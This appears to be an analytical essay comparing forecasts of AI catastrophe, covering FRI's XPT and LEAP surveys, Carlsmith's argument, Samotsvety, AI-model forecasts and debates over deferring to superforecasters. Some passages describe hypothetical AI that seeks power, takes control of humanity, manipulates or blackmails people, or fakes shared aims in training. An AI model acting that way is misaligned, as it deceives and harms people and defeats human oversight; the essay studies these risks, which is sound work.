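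### The next thousand years

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The groups disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

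In interviews and written explanations, sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. AI might do 95% of mental work while people remained essential for the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars. It might take much longer to master physical work, which it would need in order to control resources. People might decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

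Concerned participants replied that AI could act through computer systems or by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, so it wouldn't need good robots. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, leaving little time between useful AI and AI that no one could control.

The groups came closer to agreeing when FRI asked about a wider range of disasters caused by AI over a much longer period: extinction, a halving of the human population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

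| When one of these disasters happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics implied a 30% chance of disaster within a thousand years, and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe, only later. That is true, but much of the agreement comes from counting widespread misery, as well as death, as disaster. The sceptics put the chance that people misusing AI would make humanity miserable by 2100 at 4%, and the concerned group put it at 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%.

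The disagreement also remained when the question allowed for survivors. FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the two groups' median answers were 1% and 32%.

The groups also disagreed about economic growth. Sceptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and concerned participants gave 43%. Every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But people on both sides disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four thought it made no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

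### Success or failure by default

One concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, suggested why intelligent people could reach such different numbers from the same facts. In Teshi's view, sceptics multiply together the probabilities of everything that must happen for humanity to die out, while concerned people do the same for everything that must happen for humanity to survive.

Suppose each list has five steps, and each step has a 70% chance of happening. All five then happen only about 17% of the time. The risk of extinction is about 17% if these are the steps to extinction, and about 83% if they are the steps to survival. The same method therefore gives different answers depending on which outcome the forecaster thinks needs a special explanation.

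FRI thinks differences like this are not only about AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group was more willing to follow an argument to an unfamiliar conclusion. The sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems actually seeking power, but the concerned group thought there might be little time to act once that evidence appeared.

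A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the study covered only AI, so it can't show whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or makes an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another commenter thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break from the past have to explain why, while those who expect continuity can just point to the past. A study of the same people debating something other than AI could test both suggestions.

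### Carlsmith's argument, one step at a time

Good Judgment's project makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities.

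| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that can plan and understands its own strategic position | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use it | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 58% | 40% |
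| High-impact failures: some AI in use seeks power in ways that do enormous damage | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| All six multiplied together | 0.2% | 5.1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplied together, their figures give a 42% chance that people will be able to build this kind of AI, will want to, and will find it hard to make safe, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures.

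The whole gap comes from the last three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. The largest difference is over disempowerment. The superforecasters thought that AI systems that had done enormous damage while seeking power would have a 5% chance of permanently taking power from humanity. If they had used Carlsmith's 40% for that premise and kept their other figures, their overall estimate would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%.

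So these superforecasters thought that people would contain the damage, as many of FRI's sceptics did, and their doubts weren't mainly about the technology. Superforecasters should be well suited to making that judgment, because it is more about politics than machine learning. But their experience is with human adversaries, and it may not help them much in predicting how a government would cope with an opponent that could outthink it.

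Unlike the others, the last premise is partly a question of values. The superforecasters gave a 60% chance that humanity could permanently lose power without this being an existential catastrophe. People might disagree about whether a future in which AI systems rule and treat people well is acceptable or a disaster, and no forecasting record can show who is right.

#### Why the total doesn't match

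The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%, about five times what their answers to the six premises imply. Good Judgment combined many people's answers, and the combined answers to the premises don't have to multiply to the combined overall figure. If one forecaster gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each 50%, their own totals are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But averaging each step first gives 30% for each, and those multiply to only 9%.

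People may also make mistakes when they break an argument into steps. If they give each of six steps a cautious 50%, the combined probability is under 2%, however strong the argument is. They may also forget that each step assumes the earlier ones. Someone asked about disempowerment should imagine a world where AI has already overcome people's precautions and caused terrible damage, not the world of 2023. Critics of such calculations call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Good Judgment's survey included a question about it. A vivid story can lead to the opposite mistake by making people forget how many things have to happen.

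The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, AGI escaping human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. Superforecasters in FRI's survey after the XPT had given only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. AGI may have been defined differently in the two surveys, and some people might have changed their minds because of GPT-4, but superforecasters evidently don't have a single settled view.

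#### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little. He said the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much weight to give their numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

The last reason is sound but limited. If you already expect most careful reviewers to disagree with you, you learn nothing new when they do. But you can still learn from the size and pattern of the disagreement. Carlsmith might not have expected the reviewers to find alignment harder than he did and yet think disempowerment eight times less likely.

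### Samotsvety and the meaning of takeover

In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe prevented the necessary AI from being built. Lifland, Yagudin and Nuño Sempere had started the group after doing very well together in forecasting contests, and recruited others mostly for their accuracy and sensible comments. A few were also superforecasters.

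The 11 members who answered gave estimates from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest estimates and combined the rest. Some members had joined through social connections, and six had been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining, so he also combined the estimates of the other five. Their combined estimate was 14%, which suggests that the movement's influence may explain part of the high figure but not all of it.

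Most members had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it over several weeks. Nearly everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, though Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism. The superforecasters in Good Judgment's project gave a much lower chance of the same thing. Multiplying their probabilities for the first five premises gives 0.5%, and working backwards from their overall estimate of 1% gives 2.5%.

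Both groups contained people with excellent records, and both had studied the same argument, so being good at forecasting doesn't by itself lead someone to a particular estimate of AI risk. Forecasting skill may still be useful here, since nobody has checked whether the most skilled members of each group agree more closely than the groups did.

Samotsvety's 25% is for AI takeover, which people could survive, while the 0.38% from the XPT's superforecasters is for extinction, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate the disagreement. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that only about a quarter of AI takeovers would meet the institute's definition of existential catastrophe. By that ratio, Samotsvety's 25% becomes about 6%, which is still about 16 times the XPT figure, down from about 66 times.

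It can also make people look less worried than they are. The most worried participant in FRI's project went from 65% to 55%, mainly because they had thought more about futures in which AI takes over but people survive. FRI would record this as a fall in concern, though the participant hadn't become more confident that people would stay in control.

### New technology or more capable species

Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare AI with earlier technologies, all of which humanity has survived, or with the arrival of a more capable species. Concerned participants in FRI's study supported the second comparison by pointing out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents, usually without anyone intending it.

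The technology comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* opportunities. After 100 dangerous technologies, the chance that the next one kills everyone would be about 1%. Getting down to 0.1% takes nearly 1,000 of them. You could reach that number by counting every invention, but surviving harmless ones tells us nothing about AI. We also couldn't have observed a technology killing everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

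The species comparison also has problems. Humans have wiped out many species, but rats are doing well, and one sceptic asked why anyone would bother to eradicate every cockroach on Earth. A concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the evidence about *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought. Unlike mammoths, which had no control over how humans developed, people choose how to train AI and can test it before using it. They also train it largely on human writing, which one sceptic expected to give it human values. Concerned participants replied that a system could imitate people well in training without sharing their aims, and then behave very differently in a new situation.

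Neither comparison is good enough to justify ignoring the other. Suppose the species comparison, if correct, implies a 30% chance of extinction this century, and the technology comparison implies none. Someone who gives the species comparison a 1% chance of being correct should put the risk at 0.3%. To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, they would have to give it a 0.4% chance at most, which is a very confident judgment about two loose analogies.

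A sceptic could reply that 30% is far too high for this century, because the comparison applies only once AI is as dominant over people as people are over other animals. The median sceptic didn't expect that until 2450. This answer is consistent, but it means the low estimate depends on very capable AI existing for centuries before it can take control.

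## Estimates of AI catastrophe in 2026: the expert panel and AI forecasters

FRI asked LEAP's expert panel about AI catastrophe in the survey's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, using the XPT's threshold of more than 10% of living people dying within five years. In September, FRI began publishing AI models' answers to nearly the same question.

### The experts' estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts that assumed slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best human workers. The overall medians in the first row come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

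| Median expert's chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for these questions, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters became more worried as they came to expect faster progress.

FRI describes the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

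The experts don't necessarily think that faster progress would by itself make catastrophe five times as likely. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to illustrate the general problem. If voters tend to elect Democrats when the economy is already bad, a bad economy will often follow a Democratic victory even if the victory did nothing to cause it. Similarly, AI may be more likely to progress rapidly when companies are racing each other and governments leave them alone, and those conditions could themselves be dangerous.

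Someone who accepts the experts' conditional forecasts but has a different view of AI progress can work out their own estimate. For example, with a 75% chance of rapid progress and a 25% chance of slow progress, the risk by 2100 is

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

Even certainty about rapid progress would only double the experts' overall figure of 5%.

The overall medians also imply a fairly steady annual risk of about 0.07% until 2030, 0.09% from then until 2050, and 0.06% for the rest of the century. This is surprising if the danger comes mainly from AI much more capable than today's. Some experts may expect safety measures to improve as quickly as AI does. A group's medians can also form a pattern that no individual member believes in.

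#### Comparison with 2022

The XPT's AI experts had given a 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, so the experts' median estimate has fallen by more than half. That probably doesn't mean experts have become less worried, because LEAP's panel is much larger and broader than the XPT's small group.

The forecasts for catastrophe from any cause support this explanation. The experts' median for 2100 was 20% in the XPT and 10% in LEAP. This any-cause figure fell by 10 percentage points and the AI figure by only seven, so LEAP's experts seem to be less pessimistic in general, not just about AI. Their 10% is close to the 9% that the XPT's superforecasters gave.

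Experts also disagree about which catastrophes to blame on AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main dangers other than AI were substantial on their own. FRI asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, but if a general started a nuclear war because of a faulty AI warning, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it counted.

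### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

Superforecasters gave the highest median estimate when FRI asked about the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Their median was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

Killing a tenth of humanity means more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times as many as the smaller disaster requires. In Good Judgment's study of Carlsmith's argument, superforecasters also took seriously the possibility that AI would do enormous damage, but they thought people would almost certainly contain it. So their low estimates of extinction don't come from a belief that AI is safe.

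Forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from a cyberattack or from AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon.

Experts and superforecasters also agreed on the timing. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. For the superforecasters, that implies an overall chance of about 18% by 2031 and 35% by 2035. The result will be more useful for comparing superforecasters with the public than with experts, whose forecasts are too similar to theirs for it to show which group to trust. If the event happens by 2050, that will favour the superforecasters over the public by 2 to 1, and if it doesn't, that will favour the public by about 2.2 to 1.

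The public's estimate here is half the superforecasters', which is surprising because in 2022 FRI's public respondents gave AI extinction a 2% chance when asked for a percentage, about five times the superforecasters' figure. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain part of the difference. People with little forecasting practice may also avoid very low and very high numbers, which would make them look more worried than superforecasters about extinction and less worried about accidents.

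### Asking AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. FRI uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family. It reports the median forecast.

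The first AIRO forecasts, from 10 September 2026, were two to three times as high as the LEAP experts' for 2050 and 2100.

| Median forecast | AI models | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

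The annual risk implied by the models' forecasts rises from 0.01% over the next 12 months to an average of about 0.3% between 2030 and 2050. FRI also had each model forecast the risk on the assumption that AI would improve faster than expected over the next six months, reaching a score that the model had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. This multiplied the forecast for 2030 by 1.42, to roughly 0.7%.

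For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Neither was above 7.5%, so both were at least 4.5%. Three of the four models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5 was slightly below the human experts.

Agreement among the three is weak evidence that they are right. All four models come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and were trained on much of the same text, probably including earlier human forecasts. The models' figures for 2100, 12.3% for AI and 19% for any cause, are very close to the 12% and 20% that experts gave in the XPT. This may be a coincidence, but the XPT results could also have been in the models' training data, or the models could have found them online. To the extent that AIRO's forecasts repeat what experts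 have already published, they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

FRI thinks catastrophe forecasts from AI systems are worth having, partly because these systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. It also points out that they can answer the same questions every week, for many dates and many levels of harm, without getting tired.

The claim that AI has caught up with people rests largely on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of questions. It generates "dataset questions" automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above them on market questions. The system breaks each question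 into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

FRI calls the best systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but that doesn't show they are equally good. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Those systems could easily be a little worse than superforecasters without the difference being statistically significant.

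#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, and that the forecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated them. An average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, according to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 and has them work together. Developers also now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare their systems for them.

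Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to defend them, but these are real weaknesses. FRI acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and as of July, it planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn.

Another objection is that an AI system can score well by copying market prices, without much judgment of its own. FRI found that when GPT-4.5 could see a market's price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. So parity between people and AI on market questions may partly mean that both are about as accurate as the market.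 Neither has a comparable price to help them judge the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

#### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus's contests avoid some of these problems. Its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by a certain date.

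In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that people were still well ahead. But the spring results, published in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), were much closer. According to Metaculus, the professionals' team led the AI team by only 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, so the gap had nearly closed even before the summer contest.

Individual people did better than the team results suggest. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system, but Wilson reports that only four did by the summer.

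Results from open contests are similar. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which many strong human forecasters also enter. De Neufville (2026) had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he isn't neutral either. Still, it is hard to argue that the best AI systems remain far behind the best people on questions that close within months.

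### From next quarter to 2050

Doing well on these questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 2% risk from a 6% risk. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance to each of a series of unlikely events, another gives 2%, and none of the events happens. Their average Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.0004. The difference is about 1% of the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions, which was 0.039 in April 2026. A forecaster could therefore overstate every small risk nearly sevenfold with little effect on their leaderboard position.

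AIRO also relies on conditional forecasts, such as the one that assumes faster AI progress. Alexander writes that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. FRI is planning tests with Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened.

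AI forecasters have been as poor as people at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. For example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the models in AIRO underestimate progress, their forecasts of catastrophe may also be too low, since they forecast a higher chance of catastrophe if progress is faster. But they could also be overestimating how dangerous a given level of AI would be, as forecasters did in the laboratory trial with novices.

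*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests whether AI models' estimates of cybersecurity risk match known results on related questions, change with new evidence, and agree with human experts. The estimates correlated with actual benchmark results at 0.87 to 0.95. A model that failed such tests would deserve little trust on catastrophe, but passing them wouldn't rule out that it shares the experts' mistakes.

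### What counts as a catastrophe

A panel organised by researchers at MIT gave much higher estimates. In late 2025, the researchers surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Their paper, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 in 18 of 24 areas of risk, assuming nobody took additional precautions. LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by the same year.

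But the MIT panel defined catastrophe much more broadly. A harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion in damage, or caused a collapse of something like privacy or democratic norms. An AI catastrophe in LEAP requires more than 800 million deaths.

The financial threshold is even easier to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Even if AI progress is slow, the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Those forecasts imply a total of roughly $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. If AI caused 60% of those losses, and an expert counted them over all five years, cybercrime in the US alone would pass MIT's threshold without any event that most people would call a catastrophe.

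Most of the difference between these studies probably comes from such definitions, because the same people give very different answers when the death threshold changes. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people, and a 2% chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. That 31-fold difference is much larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on human extinction from AI in the XPT.

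| What has to happen | By | Who forecast it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP's superforecasters | 70% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP's experts | 62% |
| A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable social harm | 2030 | MIT's experts | At least 10% in each of 18 areas |
| Deaths of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | AIRO's models | 6% |
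| Deaths of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | LEAP's experts | 2% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2050 | XPT's superforecasters | 0.03% |

These thresholds also equate deaths with money at different rates. LEAP's smaller disaster is 50 deaths or $100 billion, which is $2 billion per death. One of AIRO's intermediate levels is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million per death. MIT's definition implies only $100,000 per death. A train crash that killed 60 people would count only in LEAP. A banking failure that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count in LEAP and MIT's study, but not at that level in AIRO.

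The MIT panel may have been somewhat more pessimistic than LEAP's. LEAP's experts implied about a 16% chance of their smaller disaster by 2031, from all kinds of AI risk together, while MIT's experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 areas. The MIT estimates therefore imply at least a 10% chance of one or more catastrophic outcomes. That chance would be 85% or more if the areas were unrelated, but they overlap a great deal, so it could be far lower.

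MIT also reported averages, while FRI reported medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. A few very worried experts could therefore have raised MIT's figures well above what the typical panel member believed.

MIT's broader definition includes some dangers that a count of deaths leaves out. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That could count as a catastrophe under MIT's definition, but under those used in the XPT and LEAP it would count only if it led to mass deaths.

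## Should the public move toward the superforecasters' estimates?

Few people have time to study the arguments about AI risk, so most must either adopt someone else's conclusion or trust their own first impression. Deferring to someone means moving your belief toward theirs because of who they are, whether or not their argument persuades you. A member of the public who gives AI extinction a 2% chance could defer to the XPT's superforecasters and lower their estimate to 0.38%, defer to its AI experts and raise it to 3%, or ignore both.

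### The case for deferring

Superforecasters have a long record of predicting events better than ordinary people. An AI catastrophe would depend partly on how governments and the public reacted, and that record covers similar questions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Are very low P(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) thinks people should defer to superforecasters "quite a lot". The participant doesn't find their 0.4% estimate unreasonably low, because it covers only human extinction and not loss of control or a billion deaths.

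Another participant in the discussion worried that forecasters lose nothing by saying 0% when a question can never be settled. That would matter in a prediction market, but the XPT didn't pay people according to whether humanity survived, and most superforecasters gave estimates above zero.

Superforecasters also have less personal stake in the answer than people who work in AI. After the XPT, one commenter argued that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger. Others replied that AI developers have just as much reason to play it down, and that safety research is unlikely to make anyone rich. An outsider can't tell from these incentives which estimate is wrong, but they are a reason to listen to people whose careers don't depend on the answer.

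Another worry is that the experts' views may reflect groupthink. Far fewer superforecasters than experts in the XPT had ties to effective altruism, so the superforecasters were less likely to have picked up their views from that movement. But superforecasters are also a small community, and some of them defer to one another.

Tetlock's early research found that experts in complicated subjects often predicted badly. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared pilots with stock pickers. Pilots land planes often and learn of their mistakes at once. Professional stock pickers know far more about the market than their customers do, but their picks do no better than chance. Nobody gets feedback on forecasts of extinction, so both AI experts and superforecasters who make them are more like stock pickers than pilots. Lifland also disputes the common claim that superforecasters systematically beat domain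 experts, and Arb's review of the evidence supports him.

### Larsen's objections

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks superforecasters' views on AI risk should cause "basically no update". In an online discussion, he listed four good reasons for deferring to someone and argued that none applies here.

#### A record in the same domain

Larsen would defer to people who have visibly done well on the exact subject, because people who are sensible about their own field often have crazy ideas about others. He points out that superforecasters have greatly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and that the names he recognised near the top of AI Digest's 2025 rankings belonged to AI specialists. He admits that the evidence from the rankings is biased, since he is more likely to recognise people from his own field, and that he didn't know whether any superforecasters had taken part.

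He also doubted that superforecasters would have predicted AI companies' revenue well. He was partly right. LEAP's superforecasters underestimated revenue in 2026, but by much less than the XPT's superforecasters had underestimated benchmark progress in 2022.

Larsen's complaint was more justified in 2022 than it is in 2026. Superforecasters have recently been about as accurate as LEAP's experts on mathematics and time horizons, and they now expect AGI slightly sooner. If he is right that only a track record in the exact domain counts, then nobody is qualified to forecast extinction, including the AI experts.

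#### Selection

Larsen defers to mathematicians about mathematics because others can check their proofs, so mathematicians who are often wrong don't get far. He trusts engineers about cars and historians about plain facts for similar reasons, but he is much less inclined to trust philosophers or sociologists. He thinks superforecasters are selected far less stringently than mathematicians.

Another commenter noted that superforecasters come from the small group of people who make 100 forecasts on Good Judgment's public site, and guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could earn the title if they put in the time. Even if that is right, it only means that many AI safety workers are as talented as superforecasters. The original superforecasters also kept their lead in the season after their selection, which is better evidence of skill than exists for most professions.

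Superforecasters were selected for their accuracy on a particular kind of question, though. Predicting the best move in a chess game is also a forecasting problem, but people would ask a grandmaster rather than a superforecaster. The same commenter places questions on a range from geopolitics to chess and isn't sure where long-term AI forecasts belong. The answer may differ for different parts of the forecast. How soon AI can do a researcher's job seems closer to chess, while whether governments would contain a dangerous AI system seems closer to geopolitics. In Good Judgment's study of Carlsmith's argument, the superforecasters disagreed with him most about containment.

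#### Good arguments

Larsen says it makes sense to trust someone's conclusions if they regularly give you arguments that turn out to be clearly correct. He has talked to only a few superforecasters about AI, and found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable. They mostly argued that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity's survival. A former Metaculus employee reported that professional forecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in engaging with them.

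That may be true of many superforecasters, but it can't fully explain their low estimates. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study, most of them superforecasters, still put the risk near 0.1% after a median of 80 hours on the subject. FRI had chosen them because they were sceptical, so their estimates don't show what a typical superforecaster would conclude after 80 hours.

Judging people by their arguments is also difficult because whom readers trust will depend on what they already think of AI. In METR and FRI's survey, the superforecasters gave well under a 1% chance that the world's energy use would double within a single year at some point before 2045, partly because it would be so hard to build enough power plants. Someone who was worried about AI replied in a forum discussion that self-replicating robots could make solar panels out of asteroids, and put the chance closer to 50%. Readers who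 find this reply convincing will think the superforecasters lack imagination, while those who find it absurd will trust the superforecasters more.

#### Greater intelligence

Larsen would also defer to anyone who was clearly much smarter than he is and probably honest. He says this isn't completely reliable, because many of the smartest people a few hundred years ago were superstitious. He doesn't think becoming a superforecaster is better evidence of intelligence than a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

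Here and elsewhere, Larsen compares superforecasters with himself. He works on AI forecasting full-time and took part in one of the best-known efforts in the field. Most people lack that experience, and on the XPT's short-range questions the public did much worse than superforecasters or experts. So even if Larsen is right to ignore superforecasters, most other people would be wrong to.

### Superforecasters as a starting point

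Noah Birnbaum, a University of Chicago student who helps run its effective altruism group, agreed with some of Larsen's criticisms but defended deferring to the superforecasters. He argues that forecasting AI's effects requires knowledge of regulation, how quickly businesses adopt new technology, and AI itself, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. He says a "domain expert" in such a subject is often just someone with strong opinions about something complicated.

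Birnbaum thinks that when nobody is clearly an expert, people often give their own opinions far too much extra weight. The lack of feedback that makes superforecasters unreliable also makes everyone else unreliable, so combining several partly independent judgments is probably better than relying on one.

He would start with the superforecasters' estimate and then move toward the estimates of people who have been more accurate about AI, including Larsen himself. He thinks the important question is how far to move.

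Superforecasters aren't obviously the right starting point. A commenter in *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justified?* argues that the case for deferring to them applies equally to Metaculus users, who also have a track record and have done better on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users put the risk of AI catastrophe at 6% in the summer of 2022, almost three times the XPT superforecasters' figure, and at 15% a year later. But the commenter concedes that Metaculus forecasts on different extinction questions contradict one another.

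Lifland gives Metaculus little weight because its users have an incentive to answer many questions without much thought. When he ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk, he put individuals with excellent judgment who had studied the subject for a long time, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, first. He put Samotsvety second, followed by superforecasters as a group, and then AI experts who had good judgment but hadn't thought much about the risk. He acknowledged a bias toward Samotsvety, his own group, and was least sure where to put the AI experts. Although he often criticises deference to superforecasters, he ranked them above most people who work on AI.

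#### Circular reasoning and closed communities

Birnbaum also thinks Larsen's argument is partly circular, because Larsen judges superforecasters' reasoning by his own beliefs about AI and then dismisses them for disagreeing. Larsen admitted to "bootstrapping" from his own views but defended it, arguing that one good reason to defer to people is that their arguments are correct, and that he has to judge that for himself. He added that he doesn't reject base rates, and he thinks the main dispute is whether AI is more like a new species or an ordinary technology.

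Everyone has to rely on some of their own beliefs when choosing an adviser. The danger is treating disagreement itself as proof that the adviser is incompetent. Larsen avoids this when he cites superforecasters' errors in forecasting AI benchmarks, which anyone can check. But those errors concern AI's capabilities, on which superforecasters and experts now mostly agree. They still disagree about whether capable AI would kill people, and on that question Larsen has little evidence beyond his own arguments.

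Larsen also worries that if everyone in a group keeps deferring to everyone else, people will come up with fewer new ideas, mistakes will spread, and many will hold beliefs they can't explain. He would rather people argued from their own understanding, even if this made them wrong more often. Birnbaum agrees that groups face this danger but doesn't think AI safety researchers escape it by thinking for themselves, because their community influences which objections they look for and which evidence they trust. He suggests that people argue for their own view but act partly on the views of others.

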